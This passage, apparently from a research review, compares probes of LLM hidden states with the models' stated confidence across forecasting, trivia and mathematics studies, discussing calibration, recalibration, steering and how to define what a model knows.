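Forecasting is the clearest case where recalibration could remove nearly all of the difference between a probe and stated confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B further trained to forecast events from news articles. The model reasons at length, names an outcome and states the probability that its answer is right. The probe uses the values of the hidden states at layer 21 across the reasoning, and how they vary together.

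Across 3,020 forecasts, the two readings were equally good at separating right from wrong, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. Stated probabilities were nearly right below 0.5 but too high above it. Forecasts stated at about 0.75 came true 44 per cent of the time, and those at 0.93 came true 70 per cent of the time.

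Since the stated probabilities rank the forecasts as well as the probe does, the gap is bias. This bias appears only in the upper half of the scale, unlike the constant bias of the two-stage model, but a table that replaces 0.75 with 0.44 and 0.93 with 0.70 would correct it in the same way. The bias matters near the boundary between forecasts that are more likely right and those that are more likely wrong. If the success rate rises evenly between the two points in the table, that boundary is at a stated probability of roughly 0.8. Someone who put the cut-off at 0.5 would accept many forecasts that are more likely wrong.

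Such a correction has to work on new questions. On sports questions, the stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.089 and the probe had 0.064. On questions from the broadcaster Al Jazeera, the stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.178 and the probe had 0.140. The AUROC of the stated probabilities also dropped to 0.587 on the Al Jazeera questions, a loss that no relabelling could make up for.

Probes can also be poorly calibrated. Sarfati and colleagues tried three designs, and one that learns which tokens to weight most heavily sorted forecasts well but was persistently overconfident.

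The researchers repeated the experiment on two general-purpose models without such training in forecasting. This time the probes also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated probabilities did, with AUROCs of 0.768 against 0.669 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.783 against 0.691 for GLM-4.5-Air. Some of that lead may have come from reasoning that already contained the answer or a probability. With such cases removed, the lead shrank to 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with a confidence interval that included zero, and was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air. The calibration gap was much larger than for the forecasting model, with ECEs of 0.287 and 0.255 for stated probabilities against 0.054 and 0.102 for the probes.

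### Errors that recalibration leaves behind

Kale compared probes and stated confidence on factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics, using five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The levels in the table are averages over the five models for confidence stated after answering, and the changes are the best probe's improvements on them.

| Subject | ECE of stated confidence | Change with probe | AUROC of stated confidence | Change with probe |
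|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.27 | −0.17 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.35 | −0.18 | 0.59 | +0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.62 | +0.07 |

The lower ECE is weak evidence about the hidden state, because only the probes had learned from labelled answers how often the models are right. The AUROC gains are better evidence, because recalibration would not remove them. They show that stated confidence is noisy or rounded as well as biased, most of all in logic.

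Kale's distillation experiment shows that probes have noise of their own. Kale first trained a probe on hidden states from after the answer, then trained a second, distilled predictor to reproduce that probe's scores from hidden states before the answer. On factual questions, the AUROC was 0.696 for an ordinary probe on the earlier states, 0.731 for the distilled predictor, and 0.756 for the probe on the later states. The ordinary probe and the distilled predictor used the same hidden states, so the ordinary probe must have missed information in them. Graded scores seem easier to learn from than labels of right and wrong. The distilled predictor also did better than the ordinary probe in logic (0.696 against 0.628) and slightly better in mathematics (0.652 against 0.634).

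Rounding weakens stated confidence most in small models. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) ran a preregistered test of Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model got 57.2 per cent right but stated near-maximum confidence 97.7 per cent of the time. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance. The probe chosen for the main comparison reached 0.805, and the six probes at different layers and positions ranged from 0.619 to 0.837. Token entropy at the first token of the answer reached 0.701.

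A second margin can't explain this failure. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 similar questions. The model was right all ten times on 48.2 per cent of them and wrong all ten times on 36.5 per cent, so only about one question in seven fell in between. Most questions were far from the boundary between right and wrong, but the model's stated confidence still failed to separate the two sides. Nearly every answer had the same confidence label, so relabelling can't help.

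Larger models can also state nearly the same confidence every time. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B for a numerical confidence on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, it gave 100 in more than 98 per cent of cases. In the four models in that study that answered without reasoning first, stated confidence added little information about whether an answer was correct. The probability of the answer accounted for 42 to 87 per cent of what all the confidence measures together could explain about correctness, and the part that only the stated confidences could explain had a median of 2 per cent.

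Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, measured how much recalibration improves stated confidence. They had two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, answer TriviaQA questions and state a confidence with each answer. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state just before the answer and recalibrated the stated confidence by isotonic regression, which replaces each value with an observed success rate while keeping the values in the same order.

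| TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, stated | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3-14B, stated and recalibrated | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3-14B, probe | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.081 |
| Ministral-3-8B, stated | 0.247 | 0.669 | 0.263 |
| Ministral-3-8B, stated and recalibrated | 0.020 | 0.669 | 0.188 |
| Ministral-3-8B, probe | 0.023 | about 0.92 | 0.105 |

Recalibration removed all of the difference in ECE but only about half of the difference in Brier score (54 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 47 per cent for Ministral-3-8B). The rest is noise and rounding. The decomposition of the Brier score is consistent with this. Stated confidence had lower resolution than the probe, at 0.059 against 0.116 for Qwen3-14B and 0.018 against 0.112 for Ministral-3-8B.

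The correction learned on TriviaQA also carried over only partly to other questions. On three other sets of factual questions, where Qwen3-14B was right only 26 per cent of the time on average, it cut the average ECE from 0.542 to 0.274. The probe was also trained on TriviaQA, yet its average ECE on the same three sets was about 0.06. A correction can assign only one success rate to each stated confidence value, but a stated 90 corresponded to different success rates on easy and hard question sets.

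Neither stated confidence nor the probe worked well on SimpleQA, where both models were right about 6 or 7 per cent of the time. Uncertainty was about 0.06, while resolution was at most 0.001 for stated confidence and at most 0.004 for the probe. The probe was much better calibrated, but it had almost no ability to pick out the right answers.

### Results that favour stated confidence

Stated confidence can sort answers as well as a probe, as the forecasting model showed, and Sarfati and colleagues found a case where it is better calibrated. They trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards right answers and well-calibrated confidence separately, and tested it on 580 answers to competition mathematics outside the probe's training set. After recalibration, the stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125 and the probe 0.143. The probe still sorted answers better, with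 an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best measure from the model's output, the probability of its whole response. In the same model without this training, the probe led on both calibration and sorting, so the training closed the calibration gap and narrowed the sorting gap.

Longer reasoning can improve stated confidence without further training. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, gave DeepSeek R1-32B 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned, appending "Wait" to extend the reasoning if it ended early. With no reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. This rose to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning and to 0.88 with the longest reasoning, which matched the AUROC of semantic entropy over ten sampled answers.

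Part of this rise came from mathematics, where reasoning also changed which answers were right. On factual questions, accuracy hardly changed, but the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.66 to 0.84 with about 200 tokens of reasoning. Some overconfidence remained, since the model's average confidence in wrong answers stayed near 80.

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to report and has to explore alternative answers first. They didn't train a probe, which could have tested this. In the forecasting model, a probe at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already reached an AUROC of about 0.76. The larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B also stated nearly the same probabilities with and without reasoning (correlation 0.90 on the main test set). So reasoning doesn't always help. A model that has learned to state probabilities for one kind of question may no longer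 need to reason first, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Proprietary models may report their confidence better than the open ones in most of these studies. When Kale asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its confidence after it had answered mathematics problems, its reports had an AUROC of 0.79 and an ECE of 0.11. The probes on the five open models averaged an AUROC of 0.67 and an ECE of 0.22 in mathematics. GPT-5.4's reports separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.75, but were badly biased, with an ECE of 0.32. These figures don't show that the reports would outperform a probe on the same model, because each model makes its own mistakes and nobody outside the companies can train a probe on these models' hidden states.

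Training can also make a model's stated confidence separate right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as a probe does. Xi and colleagues took answers from Qwen3-14B, replaced the confidence stated in each with the probe's score, and trained the base version of the model on the edited answers. The best variant used the average probe score for each question.

| Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice questions | ECE, MMLU | AUROC, MMLU | ECE, MMLU-Pro | AUROC, MMLU-Pro |
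|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, original model | 0.085 | 0.729 | 0.127 | 0.697 |
| Probe, original model | 0.030 | 0.857 | 0.089 | 0.828 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.023 | 0.856 | 0.057 | 0.848 |

The verbal reports matched the probe on MMLU, which supplied the training questions, and beat it on MMLU-Pro. This is consistent with the data-processing limit, because the trained model computes different hidden states from the ones the probe read. The results show that a model can put its confidence into words without losing much precision. If every verbal self-report added a second margin of error, training should not have been able to remove it.

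On open trivia questions, the trained reports had an AUROC of 0.930, slightly below the probe's 0.948. ConfTuner, a different method, trains the stated confidence directly on whether the answers are right. Its reports averaged 0.815 on the three other question sets, almost the same as the probe's 0.814.

Cacioli had less success with Gemma 3 4B. Under the registered plan, Cacioli trained the model to state a confidence matching its success rate over ten samples, using only questions where its most common answer was right. This left almost no examples of low confidence, and the AUROC of the reports fell from 0.554 to 0.509. In a second attempt, outside the plan, Cacioli kept all the questions and the AUROC rose to 0.774. The model then replied 5 or 95 almost every time. Answers marked 5 were right 22.3 per cent of the time and those marked 95 were right 77.1 per cent of the time, so relabelling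 the two values would correct the bias, but the reports would still be coarse. The model's accuracy also fell by 7.5 percentage points. When Cacioli shuffled the confidence targets among the questions, the AUROC stayed at chance, so practice with the format alone did not explain the improvement.

According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), the confidence reports of larger reasoning systems also tend to cluster on a few values shared by right and wrong answers, even after training with DCPO or a similar method. A low ECE after such training may therefore come with little resolution, as it did for the small Qwen2.5 models.

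### Questions near the boundary

None of these studies measures the errors of both a probe and stated confidence at each distance from the boundary, so their averages can show that reports contain noise, bias and rounding, but not at which distances reports are unreliable while a probe still works.

For reports alone, Cacioli came closest. The plan grouped questions by how many of ten sampled answers were right: at least eight for easy questions, four to seven for the middle group, and at most three for hard ones. After the successful training, the AUROC rose by 0.176 among the hard questions, but the confidence interval ran from −0.214 to 0.374. In the middle group it fell by 0.233. The model gave the same confidence for every easy question, so there was nothing to compare. The overall improvement came from telling easy questions from hard ones, and there is no sign that it extended to the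 borderline cases. The middle group must have been small, since so few questions had mixed results. Cacioli didn't break down the probe's results in the same way.

In a test of the probe alone, Xi and colleagues took questions for which a model had given both right and wrong answers and checked whether the probe ranked the right ones higher. The AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B, no better than counting how often each answer occurred. The probe's higher overall AUROCs of 0.948 and about 0.92 came mostly from separating questions the models know from questions they don't. The probe also missed stable mistakes, giving an average score of 0.67 when Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option whatever order the researchers put the choices in.

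Recalibration can make it impossible to compare stated confidence with sampling agreement at a boundary. Ghosh and colleagues counted how often the two fell on opposite sides of 0.5. In 86 of the 842 questions, only agreement was above 0.5, and in 9, only stated confidence was. In nearly every combination, recalibrated confidence stayed at or below 0.5, so no question in those combinations could count as known by that measure, however far it lay from the boundary. The imbalance is therefore not good evidence that the reports were too cautious.

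Xi and colleagues could run a direct test with the answers they collected. They have ten answers to each of 1,000 questions in every set, most with both a stated confidence and a probe score, so they could group the questions by success rate and compare the errors in each group. Ten answers would give only a rough estimate of each question's success rate, since a model with a true rate of one half gets between two and eight right about 98 per cent of the time.

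## Where information is lost between the hidden state and the report

A stated confidence can be less accurate than a probe for two reasons. The language model may form a good estimate of its chance of being right but lose some of that information when putting it into words, as the two-stage model describes. Or its words may express something other than this estimate, such as how willing it is to stand by its answer. More exact wording would reduce the loss in the first case but would not fix the second.

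Error rates alone rarely show which of these is happening, so researchers alter hidden states mid-run and see how the model's stated confidence changes.

### When a model forms its confidence

Kumaran and colleagues asked when Gemma 3 27B works out the confidence it states. Their prompt contains, in order, a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and instructions for choosing one of ten confidence labels. It ends with a colon, after which the model gives the label. The model might assess the answer only at that colon, or it might do so while processing the answer and store the result.

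A hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so at the line break the model has not yet met the request for a confidence. If there is already a confidence there, the model formed it unasked. (The prompt does open by announcing an answer that the model gave before, which may hint that a review is coming.)

The researchers averaged the hidden states for 25 answers that the model had labelled "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 that it had labelled "No chance". They then added a small multiple of this difference to the hidden state in new runs, a technique called steering. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. All 50 answers used to compute the difference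 were correct, so it reflects the model's confidence rather than its accuracy.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so the model no longer had access to its answer. Its confidence fell to the lowest label. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break, at layer 25 alone, recovered 24 per cent of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none.

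The line break might hold only the content of the answer, from which the model could work out a confidence later. To rule this out, the researchers took the line-break state from a run with low confidence and put it into a run with high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps in the other direction raised it. These shifts were larger than those caused by swapping states between two runs with the same level of confidence.

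Finally, they blocked the paths that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, using a shorter prompt in which the model is asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked path | Reports whose first token changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon to the question and answer | about 10% |
| Final colon to the token after the line break (control) | about 10% |
| Final colon to the line break | about 21%, at layers 30–36 |
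| Line break to the answer | about 20%, at layers 22–28 |

The final colon token depends on the line break token rather than directly on the question and answer. The line break gets its information from the answer several layers earlier. This order is consistent with the model storing a confidence and retrieving it later.

Information about confidence is also stored outside the line break. Blocking the path from the line break to the final colon left about four in five reports unchanged. With the longer ten-label prompt, blocking that path had no effect, probably because the information also travels through the hundred or so tokens of instructions in between. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, wiping out the line-break state also made no difference. Information about confidence was spread along the written reasoning and was strongest at its last token. Kumaran and colleagues describe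 stored confidence as the main route, but not the only one.

### How little the wording step loses

A linear probe of the hidden state at the line break explains about three quarters of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. The rest, at most a quarter, arises later or is encoded somewhere the probe misses.

This puts a rough limit on how much accuracy can be lost in wording. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71. If the remaining quarter is all random error, and right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, removing that error would raise the AUROC to only about 0.74. Most of the inaccuracy is already present in the hidden state and carries over fairly directly into the report.

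The stored confidence differs from the answer's probability. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the probabilities of the answer's tokens in six ways, including the average, the lowest and the first. Together these explained 10 per cent of the variation in stated confidence, and the line-break state explained another 38 percentage points. (This regression used a fixed penalty on the weights, while the figure of three quarters comes from one with a tuned penalty.) Steering just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities of the answer's first token, did not change the stated confidence.

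The paper concludes that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question, separately from producing it. Psychologists call this second-order confidence. First-order confidence would only reflect how strongly the evidence favoured the answer when the model chose it, so the model could not use it to recognise a mistake afterwards.

The evidence shows clearly that stated confidence contains something besides the answer's probability, but it is much weaker evidence that the extra part is a good evaluation of the answer. The answer's average log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.75, separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did. When Kumaran compared the two measures in models that answered directly, stated confidence also added very little to the answer's probability as a guide to correctness.

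One result does look like noise. Gemma rated the same answers twice, once with the confidence instructions at the start of the prompt and once with them after the answer, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63. If each rating consists of a shared part and an independent part, and both sets vary equally, the shared part makes up 63 per cent of the variance and the other 37 per cent depends on how the prompt is arranged. Neither run used random sampling, so repeating the same prompt would not average this noise out. The noise may not come from the wording step, because rearranging the prompt also changes the hidden states at the answer.

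### A richer state without a better probe

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* examines the hidden state just before the answer, rather than at the line break after it, in an experiment on when models decline to answer. The researchers turned 1,000 difficult factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models first answered every question. In a separate run, each model rated its own answers with the ten labels. The researchers then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

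The study compares the ratings with the calibrated probability of the chosen option, here called output confidence. In causal tests, Gemma abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions when steered towards low confidence and on 7.0 per cent when steered towards high confidence. In a further phase, the models had to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, and they abstained more as the threshold rose.

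*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes stated confidence and output confidence as lossy readouts of a richer internal state. The evidence is the finding mentioned earlier that neither measure helped predict the other once the regression included Gemma's hidden state just before the answer.

On the multiple-choice questions, the model's state before the answer explained only 39 per cent of the variation in stated confidence (and 58 per cent of that in output confidence). Some of the rest may be noise, and some may come from a process that starts only after the model has answered, since the model gave its rating in a later run. On the trivia questions, the state before the answer explained even less, about a fifth, probably because the model had not already seen every possible answer, as it had with multiple choice. On either set of questions, describing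 the report as a degraded copy of that state leaves out most of what goes into the report.

Output confidence becomes easier to read from the hidden state towards the end of the network, where a linear probe explains 74 per cent of its variation, but stated confidence is easiest to read at layers 37 to 40 and becomes harder to read after that. The final layers seem to sharpen the choice of an answer and discard some of the information that the later report expresses.

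The probe predicted correctness no better than output confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.59 against 0.62, although a richer state might be expected to give a better probe.

The hidden state held more information about what the model would do. After the researchers removed everything that stated and output confidence could explain, the state still predicted whether Gemma would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.77, even though they had recorded it before abstaining was an option. Controlling for the probabilities of all four answer options, question difficulty and topic barely reduced this figure. The part of the correctness probe's signal that the two confidence measures could not explain predicted abstention no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51.

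In this experiment, there was no accurate internal estimate missing from the report. That may be specific to the material. The questions were hard, Gemma got only 55 per cent right, and another Gemma model had written the wrong options to be plausible. On ordinary trivia questions, Xi and colleagues' probes clearly found more than their models reported.

### Why stated confidence still predicts abstention

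Stated confidence predicted correctness poorly in all four models, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for output confidence. But it improved the prediction of abstention in every model, even when the regression already included output confidence, difficulty and topic. Recalibrating stated confidence first did not change this result.

The researchers take this as evidence of a second, evaluative signal that guides the decision to abstain. A simpler explanation still needs to be ruled out, which is that stated confidence and output confidence could be two noisy readings of a single internal confidence. Two imprecise thermometers in the same room measure one temperature, but combining their readings gives a better estimate than using either alone because each corrects some of the other's errors.

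However, if the thermometer explanation is right and stated confidence is only a noisier reading of the same signal, the extra noise should weaken its relation to abstention and to correctness in the same proportion. The figures for Gemma allow a rough check.

| AUROC for Gemma 3 27B | Answered or abstained | Right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.53 |

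If the scores in the two groups follow normal curves of equal width, each AUROC can be converted into the distance between the groups' centres, in standard deviations. For abstention, the distance is 0.66 with output confidence and 0.51 with stated confidence, so stated confidence keeps 77 per cent of the separation. For correctness, the distances are 0.47 and 0.12, so it keeps only 25 per cent. With 1,000 questions, chance could move an AUROC by two or three hundredths, but even if the true AUROC of stated confidence for correctness were 0.57, it would keep just over half of the separation, so noise alone does not fit these numbers well.

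Kumaran removed the answer's probability from stated confidence and found that the remainder still predicted abstention. If stated confidence were only a noisy reading of the evidence that an answer is right, the remainder would be noise and should predict neither correctness nor behaviour. The result is consistent with stated confidence also expressing commitment to the answer.

The test is weakened by the fact that abstaining is itself close to a self-report. A model that has learned to sound modest whenever a prompt mentions uncertainty could both state lower confidence and abstain more, without any internal commitment linking the two. It would be odd for such a habit to vary so much from question to question, but the test doesn't rule it out. The link is also not universal, since numerical confidence and abstention were almost unrelated in the small Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues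 tested.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) makes the strongest claim that stated confidence is about something other than accuracy. The study used three prompts on open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The first prompt asks the model to solve a problem and doesn't mention confidence. The second asks how confident the model is that it could solve the problem, and tells it not to try. The third asks the model to state its confidence and then solve the problem.

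They trained one probe on hidden states from the solving prompt to predict the model's success rate over 50 attempts, and another on hidden states from the rating prompt to predict the confidence the model would state. On new questions, the accuracy probe explained 55 per cent of the variation in Qwen2.5-7B's success rate, and the confidence probe explained 85 per cent of the variation in its stated confidence.

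Miao and Ungar then compared the probes' weights using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately, and that its hidden state contains information about when it is likely to be wrong, which it fails to use when it states its confidence.

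#### What orthogonal weights can establish

Weights at right angles do not imply that two probes measure unrelated things. Let $\mathbf{w}_a$ and $\mathbf{w}_c$ be the weights of the accuracy and confidence probes, and apply both to the same hidden states. The correlation between their scores is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbf{w}_a^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_c}{\sqrt{(\mathbf{w}_a^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_a)(\mathbf{w}_c^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_c)}}$$

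where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the hidden state vary together. The cosine is the same formula without $\Sigma$. The two agree only if all the numbers vary equally and independently, which is far from true of language models.

For example, suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, which vary equally and have a correlation of 0.9. A probe that reads only the first has weights (1, 0), and one that reads only the second has weights (0, 1). The cosine similarity between the two weight vectors is 0, but the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.9.

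Small cosines are also normal in high dimensions. Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. Probes with thousands of weights and limited data fit many accidental details of that data, so even two probes for the same target, trained on different questions, may have a fairly low cosine. The cosine between two such probes would be a useful baseline. The accuracy and confidence probes also come from different prompts, which is another reason for their weights to differ.

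Miao and Ungar recognised part of this problem and ran four further tests, this time using the same hidden states for both targets. For each target, they found ten predictive directions instead of one.

- The average angle between the two sets of directions was 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as for random sets. This has the same fault as the cosine, because it ignores how the hidden states vary.
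- The strongest correlation between any combination of accuracy directions and any combination of confidence directions was 0.40, and at most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36.
- After they removed all ten accuracy directions, a confidence probe kept 96 to 99 per cent of its explained variation. An accuracy probe kept 72 to 96 per cent when they removed the confidence directions.
- The directions for one target explained at most 5.6 per cent of the variation in the other.

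The last three tests take account of how the hidden states vary and support a real separation, but they leave some room for overlap. With shared hidden states, 17 to 28 per cent of accuracy could be explained only by its own directions, well below the 55 per cent that the original probe explained. The tests therefore covered perhaps half of what the model encodes about accuracy.

The separation between the two probes may also be weaker evidence about the model's internal organisation than it seems. If a model's stated confidence hardly follows its success rate from question to question, a good probe for one cannot closely resemble a good probe for the other, whatever the mechanism. To that extent, the separation follows from the models' poor self-reports.

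The high fit of the confidence probe is more informative because it shows that at least 85 per cent of the variation in stated confidence is already present in the hidden state before the model produces the number. If stated confidence were accuracy plus a large random error added in the wording, the probe could not predict it so well. So in Qwen2.5-7B, as in Gemma, the error is mostly systematic and mostly in place before the wording begins. The probe could be detecting commitment, the topic of the question or the style of the problem.

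#### Solving and rating in one prompt

Miao and Ungar found that the relation between the accuracy and confidence directions in a model's hidden states changed with the prompt. They computed the confidence direction as the difference between the average hidden states for high and low stated confidence, and the accuracy direction in the same way. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two directions reached 0.26. When the prompt also asked for a solution, the cosine was negative at every layer and fell as low as −0.63. They call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that the model wrongly treats the effort of a hard problem as engagement, which inflates its confidence.

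The name is misleading because no written reasoning could have contaminated the hidden states. The researchers prompted the model to give its confidence before its solution, and they read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The effect must come from the request to solve the problem, or from whatever the model prepares in response to it.

A cosine of −0.63 doesn't show that the model is most confident when it is wrong, for the same reason that a cosine of 0 doesn't show independence. The cosine also depends on how one obtains the directions. Miao and Ungar got less than 0.04 from the weights of two probes trained under different prompts, and up to 0.26 from differences of averages under the rating prompt alone. A direct test would be whether the confidence stated under the combined prompt has an AUROC below 0.5. Other models that solve and rate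 together have AUROCs well above that. In the study by Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B stated a confidence with each trivia answer and had an AUROC of 0.825.

#### Making the model say what the probe reads

If the hidden state contains accurate information and only the readout fails, it should be possible to correct the readout. Miao and Ungar tried this by first using the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of solving a mathematics problem. They then steered the model while it rated its confidence, choosing the steering strength so that the average stated confidence matched the estimate. The table gives the ECE of the model's stated confidence with and without steering.

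| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The steering direction comes from prompts that tell the model how confident to be, for instance to assume it is probably wrong. Miao and Ungar compared high and low confidence within the same question, which removes differences in difficulty. The direction therefore represents how sure the model has been told to sound. By design, it carries no information about which questions are hard, so all of that information comes from the probe.

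The experiment shows that the model can express a finely graded estimate in words when someone supplies one. This counts against the idea that wording itself adds a large error, although the researchers averaged 50 reports per question, and a single report would be noisier. The experiment doesn't show that the model has an internal route from its accuracy information to its words that is blocked. The comparison also favours steering, because the probe was trained on labelled examples to predict success rates and the unsteered reports made no use of those examples. Recalibrating the reports on the same examples would have removed part of the gap without any steering.

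### Which contents can reach a report

A probe can use anything in the hidden state, but a model may be able to put only some of it into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is true of Anthropic's Claude. The paper compares Claude to the human brain, where a small part of the activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning and the rest goes on unnoticed.

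Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the lens measures the average effect of an internal activation on the model's later output across many contexts, and so identifies the concepts that the model is ready to put into words. The researchers call this set of concepts the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, describe it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) as a reportable part of a band of intermediate layers. The comparison with probes does not depend on whether any of this amounts to consciousness.

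Limited access would be a third way for a report to fall short. If an estimate of correctness were in the hidden state but outside the J-space, a probe could read it but the model could not report it, even with no noise in the wording. Two studies have results that look like this. Kumaran and colleagues could read confidence from the token after the line break in Gemma, but nothing they did to that token changed the report. In Tayebi Arasteh's study, probes could read the grade of clinical evidence, but shifting hidden states along that direction had no special effect on what the models said.

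Because the lens averages over many contexts, it could give a low score to a confidence signal that affects the output only when someone asks how confident the model is. Later layers can also move information into the J-space from outside it. A fair test would train one correctness probe on the J-space part of the hidden state and another on the rest. If the second did much better, the model would have information about its own correctness that it cannot easily report.

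### Noise or a different quantity

Gemma's two ratings of the same answers correlate at 0.63, which is consistent with added noise, as is the rounding of reports to a few values. Both effects make a report less precise without changing what it is about, but they are too small to explain why stated confidence is so inaccurate. In both Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden state before the report already determines most of what the model will say.

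The evidence from abstention is consistent with stated confidence reporting a quantity other than correctness, because the part of it unrelated to correctness still predicts what the model does. Miao and Ungar's results are compatible with this but do not identify the quantity. Their steering experiment and the state's high predictability are hard to reconcile with a large loss of information when the model puts its confidence into words.

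This difference affects the second margin. Noise causes errors near the boundary, so a noisy report becomes reliable again far enough from it. If the report instead reflects the model's commitment to its answer, $d_V$ may not exist for correctness. A model can be firmly committed to a popular misconception that it repeats in every sample, and it will still state a confidence of 95 even though the question is as far as possible on the wrong side of the correctness boundary. The same report may be fairly accurate about whether the model will stand by its answer, and its margin for that target could be smaller than that of a probe trained on correctness.

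## Knowledge: whether a model can tell that it knows an answer

Measuring a margin for error requires a boundary, in this case between knowing an answer and not knowing it. Where that boundary falls depends on what counts as knowing, and researchers use at least three definitions. The choice of definition matters a great deal for half-known questions, which a model answers correctly in roughly half its samples, and a second margin should appear on these same questions.

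### Three definitions of knowing an answer

Under the simplest definition, a model knows an answer if it gets the question right once using greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step instead of sampling. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) chose this definition in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* because it takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues label their questions the same way. Kadavath and colleagues normally required more than half of the sampled answers to be right.

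Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by ranking. They take a set of plausible answers to a question, score each one using information from the model, and compute

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its hidden states, so a model can count as knowing an answer by one score but not the other.

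Suppose a model answers the question about the railway station ten times, and five of the answers are 1887, which is right. Whether the model counts as knowing the answer depends on the definition of knowledge and on the other five answers.

| Definition | The other five all differ | The other five are all 1892 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer is right | Known | Nearly a tie |
| More than half of the samples are right | Not known | Not known |
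| Right answer ranks first by output probability | Known | Nearly a tie |
| Right answer ranks first by a probe's score | Depends on the hidden state | Depends on the hidden state |

For short answers, greedy decoding usually produces the model's most probable answer. The greedy boundary therefore lies roughly where the right answer is as probable as the most probable wrong answer, while the majority boundary is always at a probability of one half. If the model's wrong samples are spread across enough different answers, it can count as knowing the right answer under the greedy criterion even if it gives that answer in only 5 per cent of its samples.

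This can make a probe look more accurate than a verbal self-report even when both read the model's state perfectly. Suppose a probe was trained on greedy answers, and the model reports that it knows an answer only when it would usually answer correctly.

| Questions | Right samples out of ten | Greedy answer | Probe | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | Right | Known | Known |
| 20 | 5, with the wrong answers all different | Right | Known | Not known |
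| 40 | 1, with the wrong answers all the same | Wrong | Not known | Not known |

When scored against greedy answers, the probe is right on all 100 questions and the self-report is right on 80. Scoring against the majority definition reverses these results. All the apparent errors are on the half-known questions, as we would expect if there were a second margin. In practice the probe has the advantage, because it learns the researcher's boundary from its labels, while a prompt that asks a model whether it knows something rarely states a boundary.

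### Probes that read only the question

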